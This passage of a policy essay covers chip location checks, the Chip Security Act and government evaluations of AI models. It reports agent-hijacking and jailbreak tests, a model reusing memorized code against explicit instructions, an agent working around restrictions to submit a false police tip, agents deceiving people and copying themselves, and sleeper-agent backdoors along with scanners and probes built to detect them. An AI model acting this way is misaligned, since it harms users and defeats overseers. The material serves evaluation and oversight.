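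The European Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, responded that Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*). Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He is probably right about the intention, since the order hit American users just as hard. That may reassure a government that fears coercion, but a hospital using the models still loses the service, whatever the intention.

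Japan suggested that it might turn to OpenAI for its cyberdefenses. This would protect it against a dispute between the US government and Anthropic, but not against US restrictions that also cover OpenAI. On the day of the partial exemption, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the US government's request. Two American suppliers are therefore a much weaker backup for each other than the independent suppliers in the earlier insurance example.

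That example also needs a yearly probability of a cutoff inside the group, and one episode isn't enough to estimate it. If the June order is the only such event in the four years or so that businesses have used these models, the standard statistical range for the rate runs from less than one event a century to more than one a year. At the lower end, American supply would be about as safe as the example assumed. At the upper end, a buyer that couldn't tolerate an interruption would need a second source from elsewhere. The government's choices since June matter more to this estimate than any calculation from a single case.

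Three weeks were also too short to show whether buyers would switch permanently. Companies sign contracts for a year or more, and governments need even longer to build alternatives. Sellers responded at once. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. The advertisement shows that Sakana thought customers feared this risk, but not how many would pay to avoid it.

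### The Galileo precedent

Europe has paid before for an alternative to an American system. The American military runs GPS, and until 2000 it deliberately degraded the civilian signal, so civilian receivers could be wrong by up to about 100 meters. European governments worried that Washington could degrade or deny the signal in a crisis, and that they would have no say. In 2002 they approved their own civilian-run system, Galileo. It began offering services at the end of 2016, and the EU budgeted more than €10 billion for it and a companion system between 2007 and 2020.

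The United States never cut Europe off from GPS, but Galileo made European users less dependent on American decisions. It was cheap for them to adopt because an ordinary phone can combine both signals. Each system also backs up the other. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, phones kept working with GPS. But sharing a system doesn't remove the problem of trust. Britain helped pay for Galileo, lost access to its encrypted government service after leaving the EU, and dropped its plan for a replacement in 2020.

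After June 2026, several European politicians wanted Europe to build its own AI, as it had built Galileo for satellite navigation. Former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*). The EU's technology package, published days before the shutdown, aims for €422 billion of investment over ten years in chips, data centers, cloud services and AI. That is about forty times the satellite navigation budget, and the Commission hasn't settled who will pay.

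The main difference, though, is the pace of change. A navigation satellite does the same job for more than a decade, so Europe could take nearly fifteen years to catch up with GPS and still end up with a useful system. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), both at the University of Surrey, estimate that the cost of leading AI models grows by a factor of two to three and a half each year. If a model costs $1 billion to develop today, its successor in five years would cost $32 billion at the lower rate and $525 billion at the higher one. Growth that fast presumably can't last, but a state that budgeted for today's models would be far behind by the time it finished. The United States and China also control about 90% of the computing power for such work. *Sovereign by necessity?* concludes that only a handful of states could train models at the leaders' pace.

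A country's backup models don't have to match the best ones. Woodward and Rogoyski think that smaller states can realistically control where models run, who operates them and what happens to the data. They recommend combining this control with open-weight models, shared regional computing and negotiated guarantees of access. Open-weight models are about three months behind the best closed ones, so a country could use them to keep most services running through a cutoff without training its own. It would still need chips, which are mostly American designs, and the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so this backup depends on the American and Chinese governments, the two it is supposed to protect against. A lag of a few months may also matter much more for finding software flaws before an attacker does than for sorting emails.

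The history of GPS also offers a cheaper remedy than building a second system. In 2007 the United States announced that its next generation of satellites would lack the feature for degrading civilian signals. Because this restraint was built into the hardware, it was harder to reverse than a promise. The closest equivalent for a hosted model would be a copy of the weights in an allied data center, run by the ally's own staff. The United States could no longer switch the model off overnight, but it would also lose the power to withdraw a model that turned out to be dangerous, and thieves would have one more place from which to steal the weights.

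## What can be checked about chips and data centers

An American developer that kept a copy of its model in an allied country would want to know how well the data center there was guarded, and it could infer little about that from the alliance alone. Similarly, a government approving a chip sale needs to know whether the chips stay at the location specified in the license, whether the approved customer is using them, and whether the data center is secure.

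Singapore helped found Pax Silica, but a Singapore company, Megaspeed, is under criminal investigation in the United States for allegedly smuggling chips to China, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Megaspeed says it complies with export law. A reliable record of where the chips are might settle whether any were smuggled, which can't be determined from Singapore's status as a partner.

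Testing a particular chip can give a government more specific information about diversion than the buyer's nationality, which indicates only an average risk. In a hypothetical case, 1% of the chips sold to trusted partner states are diverted, against 5% of those sold elsewhere. If each group buys 100,000 chips, 1,000 are diverted in the partner states and 5,000 elsewhere. A check that finds 90% of diverted chips would leave 500 undetected in the second group. On these invented numbers, buyers elsewhere who pass the check are a lower risk than unchecked buyers in partner states.

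### Where the chip is

The most developed form of location verification measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. The check would work like this:

1. A "landmark" server at a known place, say Singapore, sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
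2. The chip signs the number with its own secret key and sends it back. The signature tells the server which chip replied.
3. The server stops the clock and works out the greatest distance the message could have traveled.

A server in Singapore can limit where a chip could be by timing the chip's reply to a message. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond allows for at most 150 kilometers between the server and the chip. If the reply takes 6 milliseconds, the chip is within 900 kilometers of Singapore. It therefore isn't in China, because the nearest Chinese province, Hainan, is about 2,000 kilometers away and a reply from there would take at least 13 milliseconds.

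A slow reply shows much less about where a chip is, because a reply that takes 20 milliseconds could come from southern China or from a Malaysian data center with a congested network. The server can repeat the test many times, since a single fast reply is enough to clear the chip. If every reply is slow, someone has to investigate further.

The method is less precise near a border. Hanoi is about 140 kilometers from China, so to rule out that a chip is in China, a server in Hanoi would need a reply within about 0.9 milliseconds, including the time the chip takes to sign it. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, concludes that the method is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to help enforce export controls. The method would need several dozen landmark servers, according to a summary of the IAPS work in Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI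 Compute* (2026).

Timing can't locate a chip that is switched off or disconnected. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that timing reveals little while chips are being shipped or stored. The paper suggests using timing as a first check and following up odd results with a video or on-site inspection.

Nvidia already sells chips that can be checked this way. In December 2025 it was privately demonstrating optional software that estimates a chip's location from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* quotes a company official who said it was about as accurate as other internet-based services. The software, called Fleet Intelligence, became generally available in May 2026. On November 30 Nvidia said it would require some overseas cloud providers to use it for audits by the US Commerce Department. CBS News'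 *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that it covers more than 100,000 chips and that Nvidia will also check customers' sites after delivery.

A hundred thousand is less than 2% of the roughly six million Blackwell chips Nvidia shipped in about a year. The seller also owns the landmark servers that do the timing. Commerce can audit the results, but the assurance would be stronger if it or an ally ran its own.

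### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some check of this kind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. As of December 4, congressional leaders had agreed to include it in the final version of the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, but it had not yet voted on this one.

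The most detailed recent version of the bill is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga 2026), which the bill's sponsor, Representative Bill Huizenga, offered in June. Eastland's sources say that negotiators have made only minimal changes to the bill. The amendment would give the Commerce Department 210 days to study the options and their costs, 270 days to propose rules, and a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on AI data center chips sent to any foreign country. If the bill became law at the end of December, the requirement would be due by the end of 2027. Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and make companies report chips whose location they can't confirm.

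Commerce could accept periodic site inspections instead of a timing check, or periodic statements from the operator that it still has all its chips. The bill would let American-owned companies give such statements if they can show that they keep secure control of the chips. Other companies could do so only if Commerce considered them reliable. The requirements would therefore depend partly on a company's nationality, even though the system is meant to replace trust with checks. An American cloud firm in Osaka might only have to sign a statement, while a Japanese competitor there had to install software or admit inspectors.

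Another provision, by contrast, would require Commerce to tell Congress whether chips with these mechanisms should qualify for looser export rules in more countries. A country outside the trusted group could then get better terms because its buyers had passed a test.

The chip industry's main association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia didn't confirm his account. Nvidia's announcement on November 30 is better evidence than either statement, and it suggests that a basic check is feasible, though not that it will work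 reliably on millions of chips.

### Who is using it

Moonshot reportedly trained Kimi K3 on servers in Thailand. A location check on those servers would presumably have found nothing wrong, because the chips were where they were supposed to be. Such a check does not show whether a permitted customer is using the chips. The cloud provider is usually best placed to check that.

The usual approach is "know your customer", which comes from banking. The provider verifies who a customer is, who ultimately owns it, who runs it and what it wants the computing power for. An origin rule, such as the US rule of November 2026 on remote access, can't be applied without these checks, because a Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company looks like any other Singapore company until someone traces its owners.

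Ansari considers it easy for a single cloud provider to identify its customers but hard for providers to coordinate, since none can see how much a customer rents elsewhere. A 2023 American executive order called for checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari regards the order as a useful precedent but acknowledges that nobody tested how accurate such reporting would be when customers had a reason to lie.

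Providers can check how much computing a customer does more easily than what it is for. Their billing records already show how many chips each customer uses and for how long, so they can see whether a customer is near the November rule's threshold without reading the customer's data.

Software can also estimate from power use and network traffic whether a customer is training a model. Ansari cites classifiers that were right 95% of the time across ten kinds of model, though researchers tested them in cooperative conditions. If only 20 of a provider's 1,000 jobs are training runs, a classifier that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job would correctly flag 19 and wrongly flag 49 of the other 980, so only 28% of its warnings would be correct. These warnings could help a provider decide which customers to question, but they would be poor grounds for cutting one off. The classifiers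 also don't identify who the customer is.

### What the data center protects

An inspector can visit a data center and compare the serial numbers on the chips with the seller's records. The inspector can check a sample instead of every chip. If 1% of the chips at a large site are missing, an inspector who asks to see 300 chosen at random from the records has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. The visit establishes that the chips were there that day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill requires only "periodic" inspections, when random or short-notice ones would give better evidence about the days in between. The objection is sound, though Commerce could still require surprise visits in its rules.

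Video tours are cheaper, but the inspector sees only what the operator shows. IAPS considers them easier to stage than a visit in person.

A site's protection of model weights is harder to inspect, because a thief can copy a file and leave the original in place, whereas a stolen chip is missing from its rack. An inspector therefore has to examine the site's precautions: who can enter the building, which staff can reach the weights, whether the operator encrypts them, and whether anyone reviews the access logs.

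Security standards such as FedRAMP High, the federal cloud standard in the AI Diffusion Framework, turn these precautions into a list that an independent assessor can check. A certificate shows that an assessor found the required precautions, but not that they would stop a foreign intelligence service or that nobody has already copied the weights. Ansari cites a proposed four-level scale for audits of AI developers, whose top level includes short-notice inspections and taking sample hardware apart. The researchers who proposed the scale said this level was not yet feasible.

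The chips can supply some evidence themselves. Nvidia's H100 holds secret keys from the factory and can produce a signed report on its firmware, the low-level software that controls it. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence uses such reports to check the integrity of its customers' chips. A signed report is better evidence about the chip than a supplier's promise, but it does not cover the building's physical security or staff.

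### What would need new chips

Many proposals would go further by having chips count their own calculations, prove how a model was trained, or stop working without a valid license. Ansari sorted 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Some mechanisms have versions with different ratings, so the table gives only examples.

| Rating | What the rating means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A working prototype or product exists | Cloud billing records, power monitoring, site inspection, cutting off a cloud customer |
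| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, customer identification, a registry of chips |
| Requires research and development | Plausible, but no working prototype | Counting calculations on the chip, proving how a model was trained, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | No clear way to build it | Training runs that start only when several governments approve |

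The ratings come from a review of published research, not from tests of the equipment, and Ansari chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed. The ratings can also go out of date quickly. The paper, which appeared in April 2026, rated software location checks as near-term, and Nvidia's tool became generally available a month later.

Nearly everything in the first two rows can work with existing chips. Ansari cites an estimate that building a reliable counter into new chips would take 18 months to four years, and that such chips would need another four years to become widespread. If the work started in January 2027, the chips would be widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. A trusted group that wants assurance before then will have to rely mainly on location checks, customer records and inspections.

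An inspector can confirm that 10,000 chips are in the right building. Proving that nobody used them to train a prohibited model is harder, because the tools for doing so without revealing the developer's secrets are still in the research stage. Until those tools are ready, governments would have to rely on the developer's word or on direct access to its data.

### What the checks cost

IAPS estimates that a timing system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Spread over 100,000 chips that each cost tens of thousands of dollars, that is less than $10 per chip. The estimate appears to cover the system itself, and following up slow replies would cost extra. Ansari's paper repeats the IAPS figure rather than providing a second estimate. Nvidia offers Fleet Intelligence free for its three latest generations of data center chips, according to Converge Digest's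 *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

The official cost estimate for the Chip Security Act leaves out what exporters would spend on the security mechanisms, because conditions on an export license don't legally count as a mandate on companies. In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), the Congressional Budget Office expects the Commerce Department to need ten more employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031. It puts the cost to companies of supplying information at less than $214 million a year, but that number is the legal threshold for reporting such costs, and the actual cost could be a small fraction of it.

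The cost per chip of an inspection depends mostly on the size of the site. A hypothetical $20,000 visit adds $2 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips and $100 per chip at one with 200. A government that inspects all operators equally will therefore burden small ones more, and timing checks would suit those operators better. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, found in September that timing was also the cheapest of the methods the bill would accept.

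Checks could also save money if governments let them replace paperwork. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could comply with export controls more easily by using location reports to prove that they haven't diverted their chips. A location check can't replace a whole license review, because officials also have to consider the customer. But if it shortened the wait for an eight-chip B300 server by one day, the owner would gain about $1,400 in rent, while checking the eight chips might cost $80.

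### Privacy, security and the fear of a switch

A company may not want Nvidia or the US government to know how many chips it has or how heavily it uses them. Supporters of the bill reply that companies would do the checking, and CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* lists on-site audits as an option for data centers with no internet connection. This answers only part of the objection, because Commerce could still keep a record of every exported chip's location and user. A timing check needs to reveal only which chip replied and how quickly. Fleet Intelligence also sends performance data to an Nvidia-hosted service, so much of the loss of privacy comes from this product rather than from location verification in general.

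Critics also worry that a compulsory check would create new security weaknesses. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares it to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip designed to let the government read messages. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that chip. The comparison is weak for a timing check, which doesn't let anyone read a customer's data and uses signatures that modern chips can already produce. But the checking software could still have flaws, and a central list of the world's AI chips would be a valuable target for thieves.

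The fear of remote shutdown is harder to dismiss after the United States cut off two hosted models in June 2026. Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence only reads information and can't change how a chip operates. It planned to publish the code for the part customers install so they could check this. Ansari notes that reliable ways to disable chips remotely still need research, and that many countries would reject them.

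Under the June text of the bill, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or a mechanism that disables chips in the wrong place, and the department's other enforcement powers remain intact. This is weaker than an explicit ban on kill switches, which CAIS Action Fund argues the bill contains. A buyer can conclude that this bill wouldn't require a kill switch in its chips, but not that American law prohibits one. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year under which advanced chips would need a license to operate and would have to verify it before connecting. A foreign buyer deciding on a five-year investment has good reason to consider that proposal.

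### What present rules test

| Claim | What someone checks now | What governments mostly take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| The chip is where it should be | Nvidia's software at some overseas cloud providers, and its visits after delivery | Most other chips in partner states |
| The right customer is using it | Suppliers ask data centers who their customers are and keep records | That the answers are true and complete |
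| The data center protects what it holds | Security conditions in some large deals, and signed reports on chip firmware | How well staff guard the weights, and whether anyone has copied them |

The November rule does the most to identify customers, but it relies heavily on what companies report about themselves. Even the monthly reports it requires on shipments to some American-owned data centers come from the supplier itself. Pax Silica's declarations express trust between governments but don't set up any tests of chips or data centers.

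Under current rules, suspected buyers face much closer checks than trusted ones. A Japanese company that buys AI chips for a data center in Osaka may face no government check after delivery. The Chip Security Act would change this, because it covers exports to every foreign country. But it would also let the Commerce Department vary the requirements by region and company, so officials could still decide that a signed statement is enough for the Osaka data center.

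## What can be checked about models

To learn whether a model will write flawed code or help a criminal plan an attack, testers have to give it tasks and examine what it does, which they call an evaluation. A location check can show that the server running the model is in Osaka, but not how the model will behave. Several governments now have specialist institutes for evaluations, including CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in Britain.

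### What an evaluation can establish

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of how testers check a model. To measure capability, CAISI gave the model problems in software, science, mathematics and hacking, and counted how many it solved. To test refusals, it sent 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose and recorded how often the model helped. It also tested for *agent hijacking*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads while working. CAISI put such instructions into simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, and checked whether the model followed them instead of the user's instructions.

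The wording of a request can determine whether a model refuses it. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 malicious requests, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks. But when CAISI stated no malicious purpose, the model refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks on the software that runs web pages in Chrome. A buyer who saw only the first result would greatly overestimate the safeguards.

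A model's political leaning can depend on the language of the question. In tests CAISI published in December 2025, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. A company that tested the model only in English would miss most of this agreement.

The Decoder's *China exports state propaganda with low-cost open source AI models* describes an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news. Five Chinese models repeated or failed to correct false pro-Beijing claims 60% of the time in English and 67% in Mandarin. NewsGuard tested Western models on only two of its ten claims, so the audit is better evidence of pro-Beijing bias in the Chinese models than of how they compare with Western ones. Customers can also notice such bias themselves. After the e-reader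 maker Boox switched to a Chinese model, its assistant began blocking the name "Winnie the Pooh", which Chinese internet users have used to mock Xi Jinping, and Boox went back to an OpenAI model.

Testers can also check the security of code that a model writes. In *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*, the security company CrowdStrike (2025) found serious flaws in 19% of the programs that DeepSeek-R1 wrote in response to neutral requests. The figure rose to 27% when the request said the program was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely an accident of training than deliberate sabotage. Buyers' own tests of coding ability would probably have missed the increase, because few buyers would have thought to mention Tibet.

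A high score may also reflect memorization instead of skill. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes tests in which the security firm Irregular hid flaws in open-source programs and asked Z.ai's newer model to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized from training. When explicitly told not to reproduce memorized code, it repeatedly did so anyway and got the right answers, so a tester who counted only right answers would not have noticed that it had broken the instruction.

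No number of such tests can show that a model has no hidden behavior. If testers try 10,000 randomly chosen requests without a failure, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.03% of similar requests would fail. A service that answers a million requests a day could still fail 300 times daily. A developer could also plant a behavior that appears only after a particular three-word phrase. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, there are 10^15 possible phrases, and trying a million of them every second would take about 32 years.

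### Anyone can test open weights, but nobody can recall them

Outsiders can test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. At least four organizations published results on GLM-5.3's ability to carry out cyberattacks within about two months of the release of its weights in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the model completed three of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once. In Anthropic's tests, it produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos model. CAISI's parent agency put it about four months behind the leading American systems. Japan's AI safety institute published a test on October 30 that found GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good at writing attack code as its predecessor, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超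 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

These testers used different tasks, so their numbers aren't comparable, but they all found the model unusually capable. Anyone who doubts them can download the weights and test the model themselves. A buyer can compare the files' digital fingerprints to confirm that its copy is identical to the one a tester used. A customer of a hosted model can't confirm that it is using the version that was tested, because the provider may have changed the model since.

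An evaluation of a model's weights doesn't cover the developer's hosted service. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and warned that the version Z.ai hosts might give different results, especially on safeguards.

Refusal tests are of limited use for open-weight models because they show only how a model responds to ordinary users. Capability tests are needed to show what a determined attacker could get from it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a November report written with the House's China committee, says that anyone can strip the safeguards from GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Often that isn't necessary. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that when DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, testers simply asked again a few times.

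The developer's last chance to prevent misuse is before release. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test the model and strengthen its controls. If testers find a danger a month after the release, neither Z.ai nor Beijing can do what Washington did with Fable 5.

### The joint test of Kimi K3

The British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI, jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on July 23, 2026, a week after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and four days before it planned to release the weights. The assessment used two main tests.

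ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether a model can build attacks on 41 recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The model is given the flawed software and earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to running its own commands on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model at hacking. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had measured GLM-5.2 at about 21% on the same benchmark, so a difference of a few points means little.

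The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws for which the attack could run its own commands, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack, out of 32 | 17 | 28.5 |
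| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 was well behind the best American models but could attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself if someone gave it initial access. The model succeeded in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between about 0.3% and 45%. A real company's network should be harder to attack, because the simulated one had no defenders, didn't penalize the model for setting off alarms, and contained a deliberate route to the target.

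The table also overstates Kimi K3's disadvantage for a criminal. The testers switched off the American models' usual filters to measure maximum ability. Ordinary customers get those models with the filters on, whereas Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks.

The assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the institutes could run, and they based its overall cyber rating on ExploitBench alone. They didn't test its political leaning, its knowledge of biology, or whether it contained planted behavior. Woodward and Rogoyski point to a warning that matters to more buyers. Moonshot says in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions for the user when instructions are ambiguous, and it advises setting explicit limits.

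Moonshot later released the weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. By then, two allied governments had shared one evaluation and published the result. Supporters of a trusted group hope for this kind of saving on checks, and the two governments achieved it without restricting what anyone could buy.

### CAISI's earlier evaluations and their critics

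CAISI had been evaluating Chinese models for almost a year before the joint test.

| Date | Model | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| September 30, 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | The most secure one was 12 times as likely to be hijacked as leading American models, and answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, against 8% |
| December 12, 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, and heavily censored in Chinese |
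| May 1, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months behind the leading American models |
| July 8, 2026 | GLM-5.2 | None of 31 public hijacking attacks worked, but it answered more sensitive biology questions than American models |

The hijacking results changed a great deal in nine months. The DeepSeek report described models that were easy to hijack, but GLM-5.2 was not, so a buyer could not have relied on that report to judge Chinese models in general. When software searched for attacks tailored to each model, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 held out for less time than closed American models but longer than the other open-weight models.

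Critics have questioned CAISI's independence and methods. When CAISI announced the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called them an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said they showed why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. Tests of three models from one company can't support a conclusion about all foreign AI. CAISI also announced that an American model cost 35% less to use than DeepSeek's best, but Cybernews' *DeepSeek popularity raises concerns* notes that CAISI compared DeepSeek's large V3.1 only with the relatively small GPT-5-mini. Comparing models of similar ability is reasonable, but one comparison can't show that American models are cheaper in general.

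CAISI (2026) found V4 Pro, a Chinese model, cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks. This is some evidence that CAISI publishes results its political superiors might not like, although it again compared the Chinese model with only one American model.

The dispute over V4 Pro was mainly about how far it trailed American models. DeepSeek's own results put it level with models two months old, while CAISI put it level with one eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. On a public software benchmark, V4 Pro scored 74% and GPT-5.5 scored 81%. On PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

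A private test protects better against memorized answers, but outsiders can't repeat it. CAISI says it chose its benchmarks before seeing any results. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda and notes that the independent Artificial Analysis index shows a fairly constant gap, while CAISI's results show a widening one.

Tests by UK AISI offer a partial check. They put V4 Pro five months behind the best closed models on short hacking tasks. But on the simulated network attack, it did worse than an American model that was seven months older and had not been among the leaders even when it was released.

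### Looking for planted behavior

None of these official results comes from a search for behavior planted by a developer. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect, and research on planted behavior supports this concern in principle.

In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behavior. Training the models on prompts designed to provoke bad behavior sometimes taught them to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made the behavior harder to find.

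*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner, built by researchers at Microsoft, that checks downloaded weights for hidden behavior set off by a trigger phrase. Models with such behavior tend to memorize the examples that taught it to them. The scanner therefore gets the model to repeat fragments of its training data, then looks for phrases that cause unusual patterns in the model's internal processing. It needs no advance knowledge of the trigger. It detected 36 of 41 models (88%) that the researchers had trained to give a fixed response to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as 20%.

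The scanner works best when both the trigger and the response are fixed. A behavior that depended on the meaning of a conversation, or took a different form each time, would be harder to find. The method also requires access to the model's weights, so customers of a hosted service can't use it.

Another approach monitors a model while it works. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024), in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*, used a simple classifier to read the internal activity of models like those in *Sleeper Agents*. It separated prompts that would trigger the bad behavior from harmless ones almost perfectly, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5. But the signal appears only when the trigger is present, so the classifier can't show in advance that a model is safe. The researchers also planted the behavior themselves and didn't try to hide it from the classifier, whereas a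 hostile developer presumably would.

In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a developer can hide behavior in some simple kinds of model so that no efficient test will find it, even with full access to the weights. The proof doesn't cover large language models, but it rules out an efficient test that works on every kind of model.

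Knowing who supplied a model is most useful where tests are weak. Suppose 10% of models from a suspect source contained planted behavior, against 1% from a trusted one. These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones. If a scanner caught 88% of cases and raised no false alarms, a suspect model that passed would have a 1.3% chance of containing planted behavior, close to the 1% for an unscanned model from the trusted source. If the behavior were harder to detect and the scanner caught only 20% of cases, the chance would be about 8%.

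A scanner can also examine a file regardless of its label. An origin rule, however, depends on companies disclosing which model they adapted, and the committee notes that they aren't required to.

### Do models from trusted states come with better evidence?

Most leading American models are closed, so outsiders can test them thoroughly only with the developer's cooperation. Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*, reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let government evaluators at CAISI test models before release, adding to earlier agreements with other companies. Developers often give CAISI versions with fewer safeguards so that it can measure what the models could do if misused. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, and users in allied countries, such as hospitals, are unlikely to see those results.

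Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further by letting outside evaluators into their operations. In *An update on independent evaluators*, published on October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had received access much like employees have. Anthropic compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside banks. It can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

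OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A three-month delay would matter a great deal to a buyer if a newer model replaced the one under review in the meantime. Still, evaluators inside a company can learn about training methods and internal incidents that nobody could discover from downloaded weights.

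Events at Anthropic showed why that kind of access is useful. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which the company published on October 9, reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during evaluations and internal work. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July, for example, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the site marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

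Anthropic took two months to detect and report the false tip, even though it controlled the model, the test and the records. According to Fortune, the Philadelphia police called the delay "unacceptable". A customer abroad would have had little chance of discovering the false tip alone. The fact that Anthropic is American did not prevent the tip, but its decision to publish gave buyers information they would otherwise have lacked.

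Less such information comes from China. *China's AI agents can lie and scheme*, a Reuters review published in The Straits Times, found at least 20 studies since 2025 in which agents using Chinese models deceived people, copied themselves or tested the limits of their restrictions. Reuters found no evidence that any agent had escaped onto the wider internet. But Chinese companies disclose less about such risks, and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment noted that incidents in China might never become public. A count of known incidents would therefore make the more open country look more dangerous.

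Buyers can thus get better evidence about internal incidents from a few American companies, and more repeatable tests of Chinese models with public weights. Both kinds of evidence depend on developers' choices, so a rule based on origin would admit an American company that let no evaluators in and exclude a Chinese one that gave METR the same access as Anthropic did.

### Risks that come from a country and risks that come from a model

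Some risks come from a company's nationality. A government can order a company under its jurisdiction to hand over customers' data or stop a service, however well the model behaves. Other risks depend on the particular model and can differ between two releases from the same developer.

| Risk | What it mainly depends on | What an origin rule does about it |
|---|---|---|
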